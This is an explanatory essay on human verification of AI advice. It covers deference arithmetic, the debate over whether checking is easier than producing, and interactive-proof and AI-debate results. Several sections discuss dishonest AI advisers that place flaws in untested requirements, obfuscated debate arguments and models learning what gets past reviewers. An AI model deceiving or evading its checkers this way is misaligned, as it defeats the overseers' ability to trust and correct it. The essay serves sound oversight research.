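# When people can no longer check AI advice: capability thresholds for human verification

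## What it means to check an AI's advice, and what a threshold is

An AI adviser is a system that gives people an answer, a recommendation or an argument and leaves the decision to them. Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on this arrangement. People would use AI systems' abilities without letting the systems act on their own, and someone would check each piece of advice before anyone acted on it. The checker is the person who decides, alone or with tools, whether to accept the advice.

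Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that even a very general AI would be far safer as a "tool" than as an "agent" that carries out whatever plan scores highest. His model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He thought a tool AI might misread a question, but saw no reason to expect it to trick people. The relevant part of his critique circulates as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes AI systems in which people stay closely involved and delegate no key decision, though it calls them only "probably, in principle" manageable. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also treats AI as a tool that people can and should control. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests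 in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that AI systems should ask for approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action, so the AI might need to teach them the background and quiz them on it. Schulman admits that this would slow everything down and that there would be pressure to drop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, answered Karnofsky the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He objected that people would soon have to take the system's answers on faith. An honest explanation of why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move would be a search tree of billions of positions. If a far more capable system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm for themselves that the molecule would fold as promised. Yudkowsky thought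 that demanding understandable plans would create a new problem, because the system would then be choosing its words for their effect on the listener. If he is right, putting a person between the system and the world protects much less than it seems to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who act on its answers.

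### Ways of checking

Verification means checking whether advice is right without assuming that the adviser is competent and honest. If a stranger tells a traveller that the train leaves from platform 4, the traveller can verify this by looking at the departure board. Deference means accepting advice because of who gives it, without checking its content. Most patients defer when they take the tablets their doctor prescribes.

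In an outcome check, a person judges advice by what happens when someone follows or tests it, as when a cook tries a new recipe and tastes the result. In an argument check, the person examines the reasons for the advice. For example, a homeowner might read a builder's estimate line by line and ask why the roof has to come off. A certificate is evidence that a weak checker can test mechanically. A completed sudoku is a certificate because a child who could not solve the puzzle can still confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit once.

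None of these checks covers everything. An outcome check works only if the outcome arrives in time and people can tolerate a failure, and it leaves the reasoning untested. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, makes the general point that a human check is only as strong as the layer it can observe. An argument check tests the reasoning but not the outcome, and reasons that read well may still leave out the fact that matters. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) also observes that fluent English can persuade without being valid.

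Certificates are the strongest but narrowest check. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, describes an AI that supplies a formal proof with its result, and a proof assistant (a program that tests every step) that rejects the proof if it is wrong. Cook thinks a bug in the proof assistant is much less likely than a proof of the wrong statement. His example is collision-avoidance software for drones whose formal guarantee held only if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

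### Three things a person may be unable to do

People often slide from "nobody could have come up with this" to "nobody can check this". At least three situations hide in that slide.

In the mildest case, the person could not have produced the advice. That alone does no harm. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, gives the example of a developer who cannot write an optimal sorting algorithm but can verify that one works. It is disputed whether checking is generally easier than producing. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, holds that checking is not easier for open-ended modelling or research-level argument, because no bounded check exists and judging the work takes full competence in the subject.

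In a more serious case, the person could not check the advice unaided. Yudkowsky's protein example is of this kind, so it proves less than he wanted. Nobody can tell by looking whether a sequence folds as predicted, but a laboratory can make the protein and determine its shape. Much of engineering already works this way. When advice is beyond any available reviewer, *HAIF* recommends automated testing and formal verification over what it calls "performative human review". The tools must be independent of the adviser, because otherwise relying on them still means trusting the adviser.

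The last situation is that the person could not check the advice even with tools and time. Only here does acting on the advice leave no alternative to trusting the adviser. Advice on a national strategy is a plausible candidate, because the results take decades to come in and nobody ever sees how the rejected strategy would have turned out. (A check can also exist and cost more than anyone will spend on it, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats as a limit set by verification budgets.)

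The verification threshold for a given kind of advice is the point beyond which using the available checks works no better than accepting the advice unchecked. A checker can reach it well before checking becomes impossible, because a check that still catches some errors also rejects some good advice. Past a certain point, the good advice lost outweighs the errors avoided.

### When checking beats deferring

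Simple arithmetic locates that point; it is not a published result. Take a yes-or-no question on which the adviser is right with probability *p*. The checker rejects wrong advice with probability *d* and right advice with probability *f*, and rejecting a "yes" means acting on "no". Someone who defers gets the right answer with probability *p*. Someone who checks gets it with probability

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*.

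Checking therefore gains (1 − *p*)*d* and loses *pf*. If both kinds of error cost the same, it helps only when

*d*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The right-hand side is the odds that the adviser is right. The table applies the test to a fairly good checker, who catches 64% of wrong advice and rejects 5% of right advice, a ratio of about 13.

| Adviser right | Ratio *d*/*f* needed | Right after this person's check |
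|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 87% |
| 90% | 9 | 92% |
| 99% | 99 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 95% |

The break-even point lies near 93%. As the adviser improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake, so checking stops helping at that point even though the checker's skill hasn't changed.

The odds that a model's answer is correct can change quickly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that human experts with doctorates correctly answer about 65% of the questions in GPQA, a science benchmark. The best GPT-4 baseline scored 39% in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scored about 94%, so the odds rose from below one to about sixteen. Because GPQA is multiple-choice, a checker who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one, which makes the test harder for the checker to pass.

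People who check advice can do worse than if they had simply followed it, even when the adviser is mediocre. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets, from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the advice contradicted their first judgement, people switched to it in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Right advice contradicted people's first judgement in 21% of all cases, and wrong advice did so in 13%. If people never reject advice they already agree with, as Berger and colleagues also assume, they rejected about 0.45 of the wrong advice (*d*) and about 0.18 of the right advice (*f*). The ratio of *d* to *f* is therefore 2.5, but checking improves on deference only if that ratio exceeds the odds that the AI is right, which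 were 3.3. Always following the AI would have been right three or four percentage points more often. In some of the datasets, however, people with advice did beat the AI alone.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured the same trade-off on 3,957 items, including judgements about unsafe actions and deception by AI systems. Panels of three people were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of items, and wrong where it was right on 15.5%, so letting them overrule the AI every time would have slightly lowered accuracy. Panels that saw the AI's three most likely answers agreed with it more when it was right, but they were right on only 20.6% of the items it got wrong, compared with 36.7% for panels that didn't see them. Their ratio on the test above was about 1.3, compared with about 1.5 for the unassisted panels, and both were below the 1.9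 needed for overruling the AI to improve accuracy. Because these were comparisons between groups, they do not prove that the assistance caused the drop.

Ideally, the human answer would be used only where it is better, but someone has to know where that is. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. Choosing between the two answers by stated confidence raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI's own 68.9%.

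A more suspicious checker catches more errors, which raises *d*, but also raises more false alarms, which raises *f*. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a numerical illustration in which reviewers who are out of practice detect 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% at a rate of 20%. The ratio *d*/*f* therefore drops from 4.3 to 2.5.

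A checker who keeps to old habits ends up less accurate than one who simply accepts the adviser's answers. A checker who knows how good the adviser is can avoid this by rejecting only what looks glaringly wrong, which raises the ratio. But the gain over simply accepting the answers is tiny. On the usual bell-curve model of detection, the checker in the table could add at most about 0.05 percentage points to the accuracy of an adviser who is right 99% of the time.

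A mechanical test that never rejects a valid certificate has an *f* of zero, so it helps if it catches any errors at all, however good the adviser is. This is a large part of why checking a proof differs from checking a strategy.

For everything else, it may be optimistic to assume that skill stays constant. The World Economic Forum article argues that overseers stay competent through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. On that view, *d* falls while *p* rises. Gan and Gan cite an observational study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is consistent with a loss of skill, though changes in the mix of patients or in effort could also explain it.

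*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which a person assisted by AI can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only within a certain range of AI capability. The range narrows as the person and the AI have more information in common. Above that range, bypassing the person gives better results on average.

Philosophers call the case for no longer checking advice the track-record argument. If an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own reasons tends to make you less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes the argument seriously but would have users hold back from full deference when a question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence the system plausibly did not consider. All four are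 reasons to think that *p* is lower on this question than on average. The test also assumes that somebody has checked enough past answers to know *p*, which nobody can do where outcomes are never observed.

### Costly errors and dishonest advisers

So far, both errors have been treated as equally harmful. If acting on wrong advice is instead *K* times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the required ratio is divided by *K*. With *K* at 1,000 and an adviser who is right 99.9% of the time, the required ratio drops from 999 to just under 1, so any checker who rejects wrong advice more often than right advice is worth having. Rare but disastrous errors therefore justify continuing to check as advisers become more accurate, but not indefinitely, since at 99.999% accuracy the required ratio is back up to about 100. *K* is also large only where rejecting right advice does little harm. Leaving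 a reactor shut for another day may do little harm, but refusing an urgent operation can be as deadly as performing the wrong one.

Honesty is the other complication, and it is separate from competence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood that it assesses to be true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately. They asked models factual questions neutrally, asked again in situations that rewarded a false answer, and counted a lie when the model contradicted its neutral answer. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show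 that a more accurate model is not necessarily more honest.

The test fails for a dishonest adviser because *p* is an average and does not show which answers are wrong. Suppose an adviser answers a thousand questions a year and gets 999 right. If it is honest, its one mistake will probably concern something minor, but a dishonest adviser with the same record may have given its one wrong answer on whether to give it more authority. The checker's *d* also becomes unreliable, because people estimate it from ordinary mistakes and a dishonest adviser can choose errors they are likely to miss. Advice can be skewed in a similar way even without lies. *Tools versus agents* argues that if a plan works only when people do not stop it, a system searching for effective plans will favour those that people never want to stop.

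One response is to design the AI to be honest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system trained only to estimate how probable statements are, with no reward for the effects of its answers. "Honest" here means calibrated and non-strategic, so the system can still be wrong. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The guarantee does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the assumptions hold, the system's mistakes would not be designed to mislead the person checking them, so its track record would again be a fair guide to its next answer of the same kind.

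## The dispute over whether checking is easier than producing

Whether a checker can catch the mistakes of a more capable adviser depends partly on whether checking work is easier than producing it. If it is, the checker can still catch mistakes when the adviser is somewhat more capable, but otherwise checking fails about as soon as the adviser surpasses the checker. Between 2022 and 2024, AI safety researchers argued about whether checking is easier in essays, talks and comment threads, mostly by trading examples.

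### Yudkowsky's uncheckable plans

Ten years after answering Karnofsky, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was formerly the Singularity Institute.) He assumes that whoever builds the first very powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", something big enough to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. His example is destroying all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only to show how much power a pivotal act would take. He argues that people couldn't check any plan powerful enough to accomplish a pivotal act, so developers can't rely on having the AI write a plan and checking it before they carry it out.

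If people could already do the job, they wouldn't need the AI. Its plan must therefore rely on something about the world that it has worked out and people haven't, so they can't foresee everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even with correct drawings, they wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody knew then.

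They could build the thing and feel the cold air. Yudkowsky rules out that kind of check for pivotal acts, since a failed attempt would kill everyone. That leaves reading the plan. A plan that uses an unknown fact may still be checkable, because the AI can supply the fact together with evidence for it, just as a child can check a finished sudoku without having known the solution. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a further premise, which he supplies, that an AI's output passes through the real world, which people only partly understand, before it has its consequences. That premise concerns the kind of question and has little to do with how clever the adviser is, so it would also hold for a plan from a mediocre consultant.

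He also sets a very high standard for checking a plan, which is that people must understand all its effects before anyone executes it. He remarks that an AI whose plans pass this test must be much weaker than people in that field. Nobody could meet the standard even for plans from a hostile human of their own intelligence, so taken literally, it puts the threshold below human level. But people cross bridges and undergo operations without anyone having met this standard, so ordinary advice can be usable without it. The standard makes sense only where a single missed flaw would kill everyone.

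### Christiano's examples from research

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, replied the same year that this claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He disliked the idea of pivotal acts. He also thought the claim did not fit everyday experience of research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field.

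When a reader asked for five or ten examples, Christiano gave several from fields he knew. Recognising a good computer science paper is easier than writing one, and even a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can spot an important new idea they could never have had, including in areas nobody has formalised yet. Confirming that general relativity explains the existing observations is far easier than inventing it, and testing a graphics chip or a quantum computer is far easier than building one. He thought the same held for philosophy papers and ideas about AI alignment, though he conceded that the evidence there is less objective.

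Many of these examples come with a condition. Checking software is easier if the checker can run it, and if the programmer explains it clearly and writes good tests. Checking a machine learning paper takes more data than the paper usually contains, such as an independent replication or a look at the code. The chip example is completely clear only if the buyer can run experiments on the chip. Much of Christiano's case therefore depends on checking outcomes and on having a cooperative adviser, and Yudkowsky had assumed that neither was available.

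Other readers questioned the assumption of cooperation. One cited Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before somebody found the flaw, even though Kempe wasn't trying to fool anyone. Subtle flaws are much more likely in work designed to deceive. Christiano answered that a firm trying its hardest to make hardware that people will *think* is useful will typically end up making useful hardware. Hardware that only seems useful is possible but apparently harder to make, and recognising a good argument that it is useless is easier still. This answer is persuasive for chips, because a buyer can run one, but less so for philosophical arguments, which may be much easier to make convincing than correct.

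Another reader asked whether checking would stay easier than producing as the work grew more complex. Unless the difficulty of checking levels off at a point people can still manage, some plans must be too complex for people to check, even if devising them was much harder. Christiano's examples can't settle this, because nearly all of them involve one human expert judging another, so the capability gap is small. They give good reason to think that the threshold lies above the point where adviser and checker are equally able, but they don't show how far above.

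### Leike's case for alignment research

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, applied the same principle in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). He worried that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate doesn't rise as AI improves. He proposed having AI help with the evaluation, which works only if evaluating is easier than generating. He thought it usually is. For example, spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can pick the smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. He noted some exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

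His formal example was NP, a class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate. A problem is in NP if there is a checking procedure *V* such that the answer for an input *x* is "yes" exactly when *V*(*x*, *w*) accepts for some string *w*, the certificate. Both the length of *w* and the running time of *V* must be bounded by a polynomial in the length of *x*. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, but nobody has proved it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) illustrates the difference between solving and checking with factoring. If somebody multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

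The definition guarantees a certificate only for "yes" answers, which matters for Leike's favourite example, software bugs. An input that makes a program misbehave is a certificate that the program has a bug, and anyone can check it by running the program on that input. But there may be no short certificate that a program never misbehaves. Leike is right that it is much easier for a person to confirm a bug an AI has pointed out than to find it. However, confirming every reported bug doesn't establish that there are no others, and he admits that the AI might not find them all.

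Leike then extended the idea in levels. Level-one tasks are those people can evaluate alone. Level-two tasks are those people can evaluate with an AI assistant that has learned only level-one tasks, and each further level uses assistants from the level below. Level-two alignment research would have no flaws that people could confirm once somebody pointed them out. Leike thought this would already get researchers quite far, and that AI systems could then help align their more capable successors.

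He raised the main objections himself. Training could reward an AI for proposals that look good to people but hide a fundamental flaw. He also didn't know how anyone would tell which level a task is on, and an AI might notice that its trainers had misjudged the level and do as it liked. He answered that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, the field is in trouble anyway, because people with good ideas can't convince anyone else and must wait for everyone to have the same ideas. That would be odd, but it is a reason to hope that evaluation is easier, not evidence that it is. Alignment researchers do have trouble convincing one another, as a commenter pointed out in a later dispute. And even if people can evaluate their colleagues' ideas, an AI's ideas may be harder to evaluate, because the AI may have learned over millions of training steps what gets past a reviewer.

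### Wentworth's refrigerator

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth gave "approximately-zero probability" to Christiano being basically right that checking is easier than producing. Wentworth thinks people get this intuition from studying NP, a class of problems that by definition have easily checked solutions. He had earlier offered a counterexample from outside NP, which is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

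The counterexample matters less for delegation than it seems to, because a customer who receives a baffling program can always send it back and ask for a simpler one. But if the best answer is baffling, a customer who sends it back never gets to use it, and that loss grows as the adviser gets better.

Wentworth argues that most real problems are outside NP, and gives the example of buying a refrigerator. He wants to know which model is best for him by his own long-term values. To put that question in NP, he would have to write a formal test that is true if and only if a given fridge is the best one, and he has no idea how. Even a perfect simulation of himself wouldn't help, because neither what he says he values nor what he chooses in practice is the same as what he values in the long run. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is best, the proof would have to start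 from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are right.

Checking fails for different reasons in his other examples. When a hundred workers build an expensive one-off product that doesn't work, the man who made one connector can't tell even afterwards whether he did his job properly. Someone reading a medical paper which reports that a protein mediates inflammation after skull surgery can look for fabricated data or suspicious statistics, but can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is right. When a contractor delivers a large amount of C code, stating formally what the code should do takes at least as much work as writing it. An AI could write the formal statement too, but somebody would then have to check it.

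These cases are hard to check because there is no clear statement of what counts as right, or because nobody has collected the information needed. The adviser doesn't have to be brilliant. The fridge salesman may know less than the buyer, and the connector was the man's own work. Better checkers with more computing power would help little with the fridge, but a replication, the sort of check Christiano had in mind, could show whether the medical paper is right.

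A commenter on the post objected that complexity theory has nothing to do with any of this. Counting the solutions of a logical formula is a well-defined problem that probably lies outside NP, and there is a simple if hopelessly slow way to do it. Choosing a fridge isn't a computational problem at all until somebody supplies a way of scoring fridges, and once they do, it becomes trivial: score each one and buy the winner. This seems right. It leaves Wentworth's conclusion about fridges standing but removes NP from the argument on both sides, so Leike can't draw much support from it either. (Being outside NP doesn't make a problem uncheckable in any case, because a checker who can question the prover can verify a good deal more.)

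### Whether partial checking is enough

Wentworth also makes the more practical complaint that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed that were worth paying to fix. He has often realized that his screen was at the wrong angle only after his neck hurt from sitting at a desk. Buyers don't know what to look for, so makers have little reason to get it right. He expects the same problem when people get alignment research from AI.

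Commenters replied that they could tell a chair was comfortable or a bottle watertight without knowing how to make either. One added that a buyer with little time wants a purchase that improves life, and doesn't mind that months of research would have found a better one. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Wentworth had argued against the claim that verification is easy, which is much stronger than the claim Shah needed, that verification is easier than generation. The weaker claim can be true even when both are extremely hard. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator would count against it only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing them. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, added that Christiano doesn't believe the stronger claim either, and thinks it is hard to verify whether somebody is good at their job.

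The distinction is valid, but it doesn't show that people can check AI advice. Checking can take less ability than producing and still take more than people have. If checking is easier only by a fixed amount, an adviser that improves every few months can eventually give advice that people can't check.

Xu also accused Wentworth of treating "some properties are hard to verify" as if it meant "most important properties are hard to verify". Wentworth answered that he didn't need the second claim. He argued that people can't safely hand over the job of aligning a system if even one property their survival depends on is hard to verify. His candidates were whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations in the way people's does. Xu replied that strategic deception covers many different behaviours,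 some of which people can detect, and that each detection is evidence about what the training process produces. Even so, Xu thought the chance of catching everything that matters in a powerful AI was "pretty low", and valued detection partly because it could help developers know when to stop.

The value of a partial check depends on whether flaws occur by chance or are placed deliberately. Suppose a piece of work must meet twenty requirements and the checker can test nineteen of them perfectly. If the work has one flaw, equally likely to be in any of the twenty, the checker catches it 95% of the time. But a dishonest adviser that knows which requirement goes untested can put the flaw there, and the checker will never catch it. The commenters' examples of chairs and bottles fit the first case, and Wentworth's argument fits the second. Wentworth's argument also depends on the missed flaw being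 so harmful that catching flaws in the other nineteen wouldn't make up for it, which is true of a system that might kill everyone but not of most advice.

Shah's own case for using AI in alignment research hardly depends on checking. Suppose people have AI systems twice as capable as themselves and must align the next ones, which will be four times as capable. If the current systems are misaligned, further research by people alone probably won't change much, and if they are aligned, their help can only improve the odds. The argument assumes that AI progress continues whatever safety researchers do, and without very sudden jumps. Because it is an argument for deferring to the AI, it applies equally before and after the verification threshold. Shah still saw a use for checking. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, he compares handing research to AI with hiring people more competent than oneself, where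 one danger is work that looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it.

### What depends on the capability gap

Yudkowsky's air conditioner and Christiano's research examples concern the gap in ability between the person checking the work and whoever produced it. Both sides can agree that a somewhat less able person can often check an expert's work, and that a person from the thirteenth century can't check an air conditioner's design by reading it, but still disagree about which case an advanced AI's advice will resemble. Wentworth's refrigerator example concerns the question being asked. Checking never worked well for questions like that one, so there may be no capability level at which it stops working.

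Many real tasks mix the two. One commenter on Wentworth's post described getting lost when a colleague takes over the next step of a half-finished program, but being able to review a finished feature much faster than building it. It becomes clearer whether the feature was the right one after users have had it for some months, but it may never become clear whether the company is going in the right direction. Another commenter listed technologies that looked good until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, some of which took decades to prove disappointing. A cleverer adviser wouldn't have made these technologies slower to check, and a cleverer checker could have saved time only by predicting the result.

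The kind of question may also affect how fast the gap grows. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that AI becomes far more capable at tasks that are easy to verify than at others, which gives its abilities a "jagged edge". His example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, scores them and tries again, on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. If Wei is right, AI will surpass people soonest on tasks where a mechanical test can check its answers, which makes the gap fairly harmless. Where no such test exists, developers have to train on human judgements of quality, and the system may then learn to satisfy the judges faster than it learns to do the work.

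## Mathematical results on how long an argument a limited judge can check

Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems take, gives some partial, numerical answers to the question of how much more capable an adviser can be than a checker before checking fails. Exchanging examples could not settle this question. To get its answers, the theory has to simplify both the judge and the argument.

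The simplest case is an argument that holds only if every step is right. If a judge rules correctly on each step with probability *r*, independently of the other steps, the judge gets all *n* steps right with probability *r*ⁿ.

| Right on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A judge who is right about 99% of steps has an even chance of getting a 69-step argument entirely right. A judge who is right about 99.9% of steps has the same chance with a 693-step argument. So a modest change in the judge's skill or the argument's length can move an argument across the verification threshold.

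Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace the worry that errors accumulate over a long argument to David Hume, and ask why mathematicians nevertheless trust proofs with thousands of steps. Part of their answer is that a proof is rarely a single chain. With a 1% error rate per step, a twenty-step chain fails 18% of the time, but if two separate ten-step arguments each establish the conclusion, both fail only 0.9% of the time. They modelled belief in 48 theorems whose proofs mathematicians had built with the proof assistant Coq. For the four-colour theorem, a network of 12,407 claims, the model reached 98.9% confidence at a 1% error rate per step, while a chain of that length would leave almost no confidence. Confidence also jumped abruptly once steps became reliable enough, which can't happen in a chain or a simple tree.

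However, this model describes how people become sure, and the same process can make them sure of something false. It explains people's confidence in long proofs better than it justifies that confidence, and it does not protect against an adviser who arranges for the supporting claims to be wrong together.

### Interaction and debate

A judge who can ask questions can check more than one who only reads. Suppose a colour-blind judge doubts that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The judge hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours always answers correctly, while someone who is bluffing has to guess and would get twenty rounds right about once in a million attempts.

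In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier, who must accept true claims and reject false ones with high probability. In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of any correct answer to a problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. It is thought to be far larger than NP, and includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

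The method turns the prover's claim into a statement about polynomials and tests it at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points. If the verifier picks one of a million points at random, a false equation therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing.

It works only when every part of a calculation is visible, which is not true of human judgement. A lawyer can say whether a clause is fair, but nobody can turn that judgement into a polynomial and evaluate it at a random point. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an "oracle" that answers questions without revealing how. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showing that no quick check of a single prover can work for every calculation that consults an oracle. If the outcome depends on every answer the oracle gives, the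 verifier has to check them all.

One way round this is to add a second AI with the opposite interest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. Each system gains exactly what the other loses. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge hears only the single line of argument that the debaters think decisive, rather than every consideration about every destination.

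Counting primes shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a billion (2³⁰). She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After thirty rounds they are arguing about one number, and the judge only has to check the sums and test whether that number is prime.

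Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who works in polynomial time can use debates of this kind to settle any question in PSPACE. A judge who assesses only one adviser's answer can settle questions in NP, and each further round of objection and reply extends that range. Unlike Shamir's method, debate still works when the judge is a black box.

A limited judge may need to read very little of an argument to check it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation written as a circuit of simple logical operations called gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the value at every gate, and the other, Bob, points to one he says is wrong. With about a million gates, the judge reads twenty bits to identify the gate and three more to check it. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for *s*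 gates, so doubling the number of gates raises this limit by one bit.

In these results, an argument's length hardly matters as long as an opponent can find the one step worth checking. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can name the false half only if he knows the true count, and the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ operations for numbers of a thousand bits. Their theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. They call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and treat their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as something to test.

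*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of her work in a form people could judge. The other, Bob, points to one step, and a person rules on it. If Alice is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, her record would include a prediction of what a human expert would say about each study's methods. Bob can go through the record step by step, so finding an error takes him about as long as the work took Alice.

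The record can be too long to write out. A follow-up post on the same work, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, points out that an AI may reach its answer in far fewer steps than a version people could judge would take. If the human version takes the cube of the number of AI steps, a thousand AI steps become a billion human ones, too many even for the AI to produce. The natural remedy is to expand only the disputed part, level by level, as in the prime-counting debate, but Bob then has to choose where to look before anyone has written out the details.

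### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions, the dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew contained an error but neither could find it. They called these obfuscated arguments.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could reliably choose the right range could keep splitting it until they found a factor, and no known method can factor numbers of this size in a feasible time.

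The judge sees a long argument in which nobody has found a mistake, and an opponent who insists that there must be one. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, honest argument. Checking a step at random barely helps, since almost every step of the dishonest argument is correct. If the judge accepts every argument that nobody has refuted, obfuscated arguments get through. Rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw catches more errors but also loses good advice. A cleverer judge faces the same trade-off if even the debaters can't find the flaw.

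Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring case would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that checking a primality test is much easier than factoring. They had no such reply for the physics questions. In those, the dishonest debater starts from a false answer and picks a related sub-claim. The sub-claim would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

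Honest arguments were also hard to defend. Some already had around thirty claims when less than half of the argument was spelled out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about the final claims, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to ask. At about that reliability, a 100-step argument has a 37% chance in the opening table.

Researchers have concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or if its conclusion stays correct unless the argument has many flaws. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and a judge checks 100 at random. If a single bad step can ruin the argument, the judge has a 1% chance of finding that step. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the steps are bad, the judge will almost certainly find a bad step whenever the conclusion is wrong.

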